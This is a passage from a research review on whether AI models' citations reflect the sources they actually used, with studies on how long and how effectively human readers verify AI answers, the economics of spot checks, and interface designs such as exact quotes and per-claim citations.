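| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved reliably on the original model. The only difference distinguishable from chance was R-Search's result on RAGTruth, which was three points worse. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

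The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several turns but here received five fixed passages and had one chance to answer. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the questions it skipped may have been the ones where citing was hardest. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that rewarding right answers did not noticeably improve citations when someone else supplied the passages.

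Every model had its lowest rate on RAGTruth. Its passages come from the wider web rather than Wikipedia, and its answers are longer, but the study can't show which of these differences matters. A rate measured on one collection of documents evidently doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based datasets. That is about right for two of the three datasets, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. More importantly, the test measures how often copied words can prompt a citation, which is only a proxy for how often the model cited a source it had not used.

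The test can be wrong in both directions. It would miss post-rationalization if a model answered from memory and cited a supporting passage it never used, but ignored the planted words. A model could also take its answer from the original passage and then cite another passage that now contains the same words, which the test would wrongly count as post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following its prompt when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the claim's words. This explanation fits the Ledger case poorly, because the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role, but it could fit cases where the four planted words happened to contain the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened. They also always put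 the words at the end of a passage, where a model may be more likely to attend to them.

The passages also limit the result. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so the model had little choice about what to cite. An agent that runs its own searches is even harder to analyze, because a page can matter by suggesting the next search without containing the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) found that a document's usefulness in a fixed set did not predict its causal effect on a multi-step search.

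### Removing or changing the source

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the passage contributed something; otherwise, the model evidently didn't need it.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove each retrieved passage in turn and regenerate the answer. They score the passage's influence as

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

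and sort passages by whether the answer cited them and whether removing them had much effect. On the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one cited passage had little influence, while seven uncited ones counted as influential.

The example shows what the method can reveal, but it is weak evidence about how often citations and influence differ. The threshold for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so about half the passages meet it, however small the differences between their scores. Faizan and Alharthi also used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and they did not run the removals on their full set of 7,405 questions because each question would have needed 11 runs instead of one.

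Repeated facts cause a deeper problem. If two passages both contain the answer and the model can use either, removing only one of them doesn't change the output, so each seems to have had no influence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes how such repetition makes citation evaluation unreliable in long documents, where the same number may appear in the text, a table and a chart.

ContextCite reduces this problem by removing random groups of passages. In *AttriBoT*'s (2024) description, each run keeps or drops each passage at random and records how probable the original response still is. A simple linear model then estimates how much each passage contributed. In the two-passage example, suppose the response scores 1 if either passage is present and 0 if neither is. The average score is 1 when a given passage is kept and 0.5 when it is dropped, because the other passage is still there half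 the time. Each passage's estimated contribution is therefore about 0.5, whereas removing one at a time would give 0 for both. The method needs dozens of extra runs per answer. AttriBoT saves money by running the removals on a smaller model, but the results match the original model less closely.

#### What a larger model does without its source

*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) tried removing the supporting passage on two small open models and a commercial one, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used 40 questions, each in four versions: with a supporting passage, with unrelated passages added, with the support removed, and with a contradictory passage added. The models could decline to answer or report a conflict.

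With the support removed, Gemini declined all 40 questions. When a second passage contradicted the first, it reported the conflict in 38 cases and answered anyway in two. With a plain prompt, the small models also declined every question without support, but they answered 20% and 28% of the questions with conflicting passages.

This suggests that models don't ignore the documents in front of them, but it is weaker evidence that they take their answers from the sources they cite. One question asked for the year of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which these models very probably knew. Declining to answer without the passage shows that the model followed its instructions about when to answer. When the passage is present, the model may still take the year from memory and use the passage only to decide whether to answer.

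The behavior also depended on the prompt. When Deswal asked the models to classify the evidence before answering, one of the small models declined only 8 of the 40 unsupported questions, mostly because it reported conflicts that did not exist. Gemini's results hardly changed. The questions were short and came from a well-known public dataset, so the test is weak evidence of how models behave in long reports that combine many sources.

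Editing the source passage can help show whether a model used it or answered from memory. If someone changes a date in the source and the answer changes with it, the model must have taken the date from there. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested a search agent this way. The agent should keep its answer when the passage is only paraphrased, and it did so 92% of the time. When the edit changed or deleted the relevant fact, it responded correctly only 69% of the time. A company could run the same test on its own system, without access to the model's internals, by altering a figure in a copy of its manual and asking about it.

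### Looking inside the model

When researchers test a model by changing its input, they still have to infer what happened between input and output. With an open model, they can also examine the internal computation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B.

They ran the model twice on each question, for example "What is the capital of Uganda?" One run included a document that gave the answer and the other an irrelevant document of the same form. The model tended to add a citation in the first run and end the sentence without one in the second. Van Dort and Heuss then copied internal values from one run into the other, one part of the model at a time, and measured the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop:

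score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference. When values from the relevant run go into the irrelevant one, a score of 1 means they restored the full preference for citing, and 0 means they had no effect.

The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark there that the name also appears in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, though one might expect them to be if the decision to cite depended on where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may be a partly separate process that runs alongside answering and is based on matching names.

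That would explain why planted words can move a citation, but it is still a hypothesis. The researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. The irrelevant documents also appear to have named different subjects, so a matching name and real support always occurred together. An irrelevant sentence about Uganda would better test whether the name alone is enough. They studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

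A model can show signs of relying on memory and still cite a source that supports its claim. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measured two kinds of internal activity in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters as they wrote citations in long reports. One kind brings in information from the documents, and the other applies what the model learned in training. The second was stronger for citations that supported their claims than for ones that did not. A model may do better when its memory confirms what it reads. If so, the claim has two causes, and whether the model used the source has no simple yes or no answer. *FACTUM* labeled citations by whether they supported their claims, so its method detects unsupported citations rather than unused sources.

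### Commercial systems

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models, and they usually can't control what those models retrieve. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) addressed the retrieval problem by saving 113 search sessions that GPT-5.4 had conducted through their own search tool. Each session contained two documents that an AI evaluator judged to support the same fact, and a human reviewer confirmed 103 of the pairs. The researchers then changed one of the two documents and had the model rewrite only the final answer.

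A document rewritten with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer than when it was written as continuous prose. The total number of citations did not rise and the competing document lost none, so other sources were probably cited less. How often a page is cited therefore depends partly on its presentation. This doesn't show post-rationalization, since the structured version may have been easier for the model to use.

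Their repeat runs matter more for the planting test. When GPT-5.4 received exactly the same input twice, whether it cited a document changed 15% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan could treat their control as zero only because their model gave the same answer every time. Anyone who repeats the test on a commercial system needs to run the control too, or random variation could be mistaken for an effect of the planted words.

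In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests through the companies' APIs. At most about 5% of cited links came from outside the search results, so the models rarely cited pages from memory. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. Across the systems, at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page that the researchers could check.

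A retrieved page can agree with a claim without being its source, so the 14% to 53% could include facts the model already knew. Claims with no support anywhere are more likely to have come from memory. An AI judge also rated them less accurate, giving ChatGPT's unsupported claims an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

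## Measuring what it costs a reader to check

Citation audits measure what a reader could find out by checking an answer. Only studies of readers can show whether people do check, how long it takes them and how many errors they notice. Such a study should record:

- the time per judgement
- the share of errors that readers catch
- the share of right answers that they wrongly reject
- the effort involved, usually from a workload questionnaire
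- how often people check when nobody has told them to

Time means little without error counts, because a study that recorded only time would make skipping the check look better. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads and approves it without checking and finishes in six minutes, leaving both wrong figures for someone else to find.

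Checking can also cost money. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that paywalls, unreliable internet and expensive mobile data make checking harder for some readers than for others.

### How often people check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a source link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

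Some of the differences in clicks on results and in ended sessions could reflect the kinds of question that trigger summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same records and found that the differences remained after controlling for the wording of the query and for differences between people, though the data still can't prove that the summaries caused them.

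The 1% figure also doesn't measure how often people checked answers they doubted. Many searches are too trivial to check, and some people click a source to read more about the subject. The researchers matched clicks to only the first three sources in each summary, so they would have missed some. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that 68% of all American Google searches, with or without a summary, ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024.

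People rarely open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample is small and the systems date from July 2025, so the results aren't a basis for ranking today's products. Some students may also have known the answers already.

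Surveys give much higher figures. In a British Ipsos poll described in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), 34% of people said they would click at least one media link after a Google search with an AI summary, and 26% said the same of ChatGPT. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically.

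These surveys don't measure the same thing as Pew's click records, since a person can check an answer without clicking its links. But the gap between the two is wide enough that a company should log what its users do instead of asking them.

Researchers, who have professional reasons to check references, also admit to not always doing so. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 valid responses. About 41% said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

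### How long a check takes

How long checking takes depends mostly on what the reader has to check. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the dataset behind it, and checking tools including an automatic checker, a chatbot, a searchable table and a chart builder. On average, participants spent 24.3 minutes and reached 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading the article and choosing claims. They were thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down.

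Participants rated their workload as moderate (3.1 out of 7) and their confidence as high (6.35 out of 7). The researchers had planted two misleading claims in the article, but seven of the 22 participants marked no claim as misleading. Some of the seven may have skipped those claims or called them unverifiable. Still, two of the seven were fully confident in every verdict they gave, so confidence is a poor substitute for counting the errors people catch.

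Checking a whole piece of professional work takes much longer. The tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on such work, take an expert 404 minutes on average. According to Lijo, reviewing a model's attempt takes 109 minutes. Reviewing every attempt therefore limits the speedup to about 3.7 times, however fast and accurate the model is.

### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check an answer. They recruited 162 Americans online and showed each of them 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. An AI model had extracted the answers correctly, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong versions too, and about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

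Each participant had one of three kinds of help. One group of 54 could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The last group saw an AI-written explanation of the answer, without the article.

| | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
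| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The group with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, whereas a perfect checker would have accepted only the 70% that were right. This suggests that AI explanations were not the best aid, even though they were the fastest, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

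#### Errors caught and right answers rejected

The published averages are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. Accuracy is the errors people caught plus the right answers they accepted, and acceptance is the errors they missed plus the same right answers. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore gives errors caught minus errors missed, which for the full-document group is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2 points. Errors caught and missed total 30 points, so the group caught (30 + 14.2) / 2 = 22.1 points, or 74% of the errors.

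| Calculated from the averages | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

These shares are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues plot each group's accuracy on the wrong answers without stating the percentages, but their statistical tests are consistent with the calculation. The group with AI explanations caught significantly fewer errors than the group with retrieved passages (a gap of 1.78 standard deviations) and the group with the full document (1.18). The paper reports no test comparing the latter two groups, so the difference between 74% and 81% may be due to chance.

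People with AI explanations missed the most errors but rarely rejected a right answer, so overall accuracy hides these differences. If only 5% of answers were wrong and these shares stayed the same, accuracy would be 90% with the full document, 84% with passages and 95% with AI explanations. People could also get 95% by accepting every answer.

The result for AI explanations applies to one-sided explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes flagged wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to check the answers might have helped people catch more errors.

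When the answer was a short fact, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, accuracy was significantly better with the full document than with the AI explanation. It was also somewhat better than with passages, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs can easily leave out something that a summary depends on.

### When a check pays

A check costs time whether or not the answer is wrong, and it helps only if there is an error and the reader catches it. Checking therefore pays when

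error rate × loss from a missed error × catch rate > cost of the check

The loss from a missed error and the effort of checking have to be measured in the same units, such as minutes. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a reader with retrieved passages catches 81% of the errors. If a missed error would waste 30 minutes, a check saves 0.05 × 0.81 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average. The check takes 33 seconds, so it is worth making. If a missed error would waste only 10 minutes, the check saves about 24 seconds on average and isn't worth making.

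To get the time spent per error caught, divide the time per check by the product of the error rate and the catch rate. Checking is worthwhile if missing an error would be worse than spending that much time.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 5% | 21 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
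| 1% | 104 minutes | 68 minutes | 105 minutes |

Readers check each answer fastest with an AI explanation, but they miss so many errors that they spend as much time per error caught as they would reading the full document. With retrieved passages, they spend about a third less time per error caught than with either.

#### What the calculation assumes

The figures for 5% and 1% assume that people would catch the same share of errors as they did when 30% of answers were wrong. They would probably catch a smaller share. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. If the catch rate with retrieved passages fell by half, people would spend 27 minutes per error caught at a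 5% error rate, instead of 14.

The table also leaves out the time spent dealing with right answers that readers wrongly reject, which favors retrieved passages. In 100 answers with five errors, readers with passages would catch about four errors and reject about 15 right answers, while readers with AI explanations would catch two errors and reject about two right answers. If dealing with each wrongly rejected answer took more than about two and a half minutes, AI explanations would take less time per error caught than passages.

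The times come only from correct judgements, and Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had made little or no use of the aid. The results therefore describe people who check rather than typical users. The participants also had no stake in the answers, and professionals might catch more errors or take longer.

### Whether accurate systems still need checking

Section 1 raised the objection that checking becomes pointless once systems are accurate enough. According to the rule, this depends on the loss. With the time and catch rate for retrieved passages, checking pays above these error rates:

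| Loss from a missed error | Checking pays if more than this share of answers is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7% |
| 1 hour | 1.1% |
| 10 hours | 0.11% |

The objection is right about a system that is wrong once in 200 answers if the reader would lose ten minutes to a mistake. A lawyer who could lose ten hours to a false citation should still check the same system's answers. Readers can safely leave more questions unchecked when the system is more accurate or when they would lose less time to a mistake, and fewer when checking is faster.

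Lijo adds that readers can choose how long to check. In this model, each extra minute is worth spending as long as the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the saving from fixing it, exceeds a minute. A careful reader therefore stops once the chance that an error remains has fallen to

average time to find an error / (loss from a missed error − time to fix it)

If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with one the reader misses, the result is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 20% of drafts contain an error, the reader should check each one for about 16 minutes. If 2% do, about four minutes is enough. Either way, an error remains in 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate system saves the reader time, but it reduces the number of missed errors only when its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reader should stop checking. Making errors twice as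 quick to find would halve the number missed, even if the system were no more accurate.

That result holds only if the reader knows the error rate and acts on it. Lijo tested what happens otherwise with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could check AI drafts by looking up nine figures in company filings. When 30% of the drafts contained a planted error and Lijo told the reviewer so, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Based on the times stated in its instructions, making fewer lookups saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of losses. Warning the reviewer that the 3% figure was unverified did not help.

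The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, switching at an error rate between 2% and 5%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) predicts similar jumps in people, because a small change in an AI system's ability can make verification no longer worth the effort. Someone who slightly underestimates the error rate might therefore stop checking altogether. Lijo's experiment used one model with its costs written into the prompt, so it is only tentative evidence about human readers.

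### Spot checks

A company can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of answers. If it finds no errors in *n* answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.85% would take 352 answers, all of them correct.

This assumes that the checker notices every error. Suppose a missed error wastes an hour, so that checking saves time when the error rate is above 1.1%, and the checker catches 81% of errors using retrieved passages. The company would then need about 325 checks that find no error, or roughly three hours of work. A system's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it would pass a test of that size only about 22% of the time. The result applies only to the model and the kind of question sampled, so a new model or a new use requires another sample.

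Random checks are good for estimating the error rate, but targeted checks catch more errors for the same effort. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a program flags a tenth of all answers, including half of the wrong ones. A quarter of the flagged answers are then wrong. With retrieved passages, catching an error takes less than three minutes among the flagged answers, compared with 14 minutes when checking at random and about 25 minutes among the unflagged answers.

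*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated something similar for American food-assistance payments. It compared ordinary reviews of high-risk categories with a method in which people also checked errors that AI had flagged. When ordinary reviews succeeded 80% of the time, relying on them alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much as the combined method. A company that uses targeted checks still needs some random ones to find the errors the AI fails to flag.

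### Checks by third parties

One person can check an answer for everyone who reads it, as on Wikipedia. An hour-long check would be a waste for a single reader who would lose only ten minutes if the answer is wrong, but it could easily be worthwhile for an answer with a thousand readers. Chatbots usually write a new answer for each user, but a company could check its answers to common questions in advance.

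Software can greatly reduce the number of citations people have to check. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues ran a program on 2.2 million citations in published papers, and it flagged 2,530 whose details did not match any record. Sixteen people then took about a month to examine the flagged citations and confirmed that 739 were invalid. If they worked full time, they spent about an hour per flagged citation, or three and a half hours per invalid one. They mainly checked whether the cited papers existed. Checking whether the papers supported the claims would have taken longer.

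*FactReview* (2026) automates more of the process by extracting a paper's claims, comparing them with the evidence and sometimes running the paper's code. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the total cost averaged $14.40 for papers whose experiments it also ran. In a test on 36 papers, it found 88% of the claims on a list compiled from its own output and human reviewers' output, while the average reviewer found 68%. But it agreed with the reviewers only 61.5% of the time on whether a claim held up, partly because the reviewers marked more than half of their claims as unverified.

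A third-party check can also cost more than it saves. In another of Lijo's tests, the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 financial briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure in them and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through.

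## Presenting evidence so that it is quicker to check

Spot checks and third parties reduce the number of answers each reader has to check. A builder can also make each check quicker by changing what appears beside the answer, starting with more precise citations to the source passage.

### Linking to a page, a passage or exact characters

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on citing systems, found that 43% of papers used whole documents as evidence, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% individual tokens. A link to a whole document is the easiest to build, but the reader then has to find the relevant passage. This is largely why people in the CSIRO experiment took longer with the full article than with three retrieved paragraphs.

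Very short passages cause a different problem, because a sentence often depends on the ones around it. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a cited sentence about a reef that doesn't name the reef. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) measured the effect by having four models cite sentences, paragraphs or groups of paragraphs. The total amount of cited text stayed the same, so larger units could not score higher just by including more. Citation F1 was lowest for sentences and highest for paragraphs. Moving from sentences to the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed how many answers were correct.

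F1 measures support, not reading time, and a paragraph takes longer to read than a sentence. A builder can get some of the paragraph's support and some of the sentence's speed by citing the paragraph and highlighting the sentence that matters. One of the eight people who tried BLIP, a tool described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), said that such highlighting "helps a lot", especially if it shows which part of the answer each sentence supports. Participants thought BLIP's extracts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. When they thought an extract contained too much, the excess was usually context they could supply themselves. For example, they knew that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon without seeing the company's name earlier in the text.

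Another solution is to let readers decide how much evidence to read. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants either read evidence sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, or received a fixed selection. They verified claims successfully 94% of the time with the ranked list and 74% with the selection, which often left out something they needed. With the ranked list, they typically read only slightly more than the minimum.

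### Guaranteeing that a quote is real

A model that writes out a quote word by word can misquote its source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, avoids this. GopherCite writes an answer, then the title of a web page, then a quote from that page. Once it starts the quote, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage of the retrieved text. Without this restriction, about a quarter of the trained model's quotes contained a mistake.

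The restriction guarantees that the quoted words are on the page, but not that they support the answer. Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. The restriction also does not guarantee that the model took the answer from the quote, since GopherCite writes the answer first.

A supported answer can also be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, raters who saw the quotes judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but when raters compared the same answers with the benchmark's lists of right and wrong answers, they judged only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that answering with a quote encourages this error, because it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does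 not make people grow wings.

Anthropic's Citations API, a feature for developers launched in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic's new Citations API*), gives a similar guarantee in a different way. The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the model then writes its answer with markers in a standard format, and the software turns each marker into the quoted text and its location. The model never retypes the quote, so it can't misquote it, and the developer doesn't pay for the quoted words as output.

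For plain text, the location is an exact range of characters. For PDFs, it is only a range of pages, but the quote is included. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages that have no extractable text. Developers who want the model to cite whole paragraphs can divide the text into paragraphs before supplying it.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents", a phrase missing from the November version. A valid pointer can still be a bad citation. Anthropic's sample document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." If the model wrote that the grass was blue and pointed to the first sentence, the pointer would be valid. Anthropic's launch announcement (2025) describes the citations as references to the passages Claude "uses to generate responses", but the mechanism shows only where the passages are, not whether the model used them.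 Anthropic reported that the feature increased recall by up to 15% in its own tests. Endex, a customer, reported that invented sources and formatting errors fell from 10% to zero, which is plausible because the software prevents those errors.

### Quoting or paraphrasing

Both systems put a quote beside an answer written in the model's own words. A builder could instead make the answer out of quotes. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems ranging from lists of extracts to free summaries. They used 480 questions, including Google searches, requests for medical advice and questions that require combining several facts. Thirty-one annotators rated the answers and timed themselves deciding whether the citations supported each sentence.

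Five of the systems started from the same sources. GPT-4 wrote an answer made mostly of quotes, then rewrote it with progressively more freedom. A paraphrase had to keep all the information in the quotes. An "entailed" answer could omit information and draw conclusions but could not add claims, which a free summary was allowed to do. In the other two systems, software added some or all of the citations after the model wrote the answer.

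| Type of answer | Words | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| List of extracts | 236 | not reported |
| Quotes | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 |
| Free summary | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added by software | 34 | 3.14 |
| Google Gemini (2024) | 48 | 1.00 |

Annotators checked quotes fastest. Paraphrasing the same quotes raised the checking time per sentence by over 40%, and GPT-4's answers from memory took about three times as long to check as quotes. The 40% increase is better evidence of how wording affects checking time, because the paraphrases had the same sources as the quotes and were almost the same length. The threefold difference also reflects the citations added to the answers afterwards, which were more numerous and often worse. Only 43% of the sentences in GPT-4's answers from memory were fully supported, and only 15%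 in Gemini's.

Perceived usefulness went the other way. Worledge and colleagues report that it rose by over 200% from the extracts to the freest answers. The largest possible rise on their scale of 1 to 3 is 200%, so they may have rescaled the ratings or meant that usefulness doubled, but the direction is clear. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave four quotes about the films and directors but no conclusion, while the entailed answer began with "No". Quoting also produced awkward sentences and left words like "bicameral" in an explanation meant for a child of eight or nine.

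Quoting probably saves less time per answer than per sentence, since the quoted answers were 73% longer than the entailed ones. Quotes can also mislead, though they rarely did here. In one case, the system answered a question about property rights in India by quoting a statement from a true-or-false exam question.

Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotes for lawyers searching case documents, and paraphrased or entailed answers for simplifying medical records, where keeping the original wording would defeat the purpose. They recommend free summaries for brainstorming. A builder can also combine forms by stating a conclusion in plain words and putting the quotes underneath, as GopherCite does with a single quote. The reader then has to check only whether the quotes support the conclusion.

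### One citation per claim or per paragraph

When each claim has a citation beside it, a reader who doubts the claim knows which source to open first. If a paragraph instead makes three claims and ends with four citations, the reader doesn't know where to start. If exactly one of the four sources supports the doubted claim, the reader will open 2.5 sources on average to find it. If none does, the reader has to open all four to find out.

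Even a sentence can be too large a unit for a citation. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, an answer states that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km. One source shows that Ganymede is the largest moon and another gives its diameter. Placing the citations after "Ganymede" and "5,268 km" would show the reader which source to use for which fact.

Matching each claim with its own evidence adds markers to the text and makes more work for the model. A conclusion drawn from several sources will still need several citations. Fewer citations do not always make checking faster. Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than those of the five systems that worked from shared sources.

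### Showing sources that disagree

An answer with a precise quote beside every claim can still mislead if it leaves out contrary evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest having a second AI system look for quotes that contradict the answer. That requires more searching and makes answers longer, and the second system may report conflicts that don't exist, as a small model did in Deswal's experiment.

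Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to record conflicts as they work. In their February 2026 proposal, the agent builds a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, the graph and the cited sources. They define four measures:

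provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between its sources

audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision, with an automatic support score and a threshold for passing. Contradiction transparency is the most novel of the four, but somebody has to find all the conflicts before calculating the share reported. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a system that labelled every pair of sources as conflicting would score 100%.

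Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. That would miss much of what makes checking slow, since a link to a 300-page report counts as a single source.

The proposal has had very little testing. The paper works through one invented case, in which an agent reports on whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. The agent scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency without a graph, and 1 on all three with one. The example shows how to calculate the scores, but not that a real agent would achieve them. It also counts a source that contradicts a claim as a conflict, although the definition includes only conflicts between sources. Rasheed and colleagues ran no user study, so nobody has measured whether the graph reduces audit effort.

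### Marking claims that have no source

Some true claims have no supporting passage to quote. Menick and colleagues' example is "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require checking the occupation of every president. A builder can delete such claims, leave them unmarked or label them as unsourced. Deleting them makes answers less complete. When asked who played Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, Worledge and colleagues' quoting system described the role without naming the actress. The unrestricted summary, which could draw on the model's memory, named Elaine Stritch.

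Labelling an uncited claim warns the reader without removing the claim. It is also easy to automate, because software can find a sentence with no citation without understanding it. But developers have to build this check themselves. Anthropic warns that its Citations API doesn't guarantee a citation for every value it extracts from a document, and that it may return few or no citations when prompted only for structured data.

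Claims with bad citations are harder to spot than claims with none, and ordinary interfaces don't help readers find them. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and NotebookLM link statements to source files but don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong. The paper introduces a tool that directs readers to those statements. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with notes from an outside fact-checker, which raised error verifiability.

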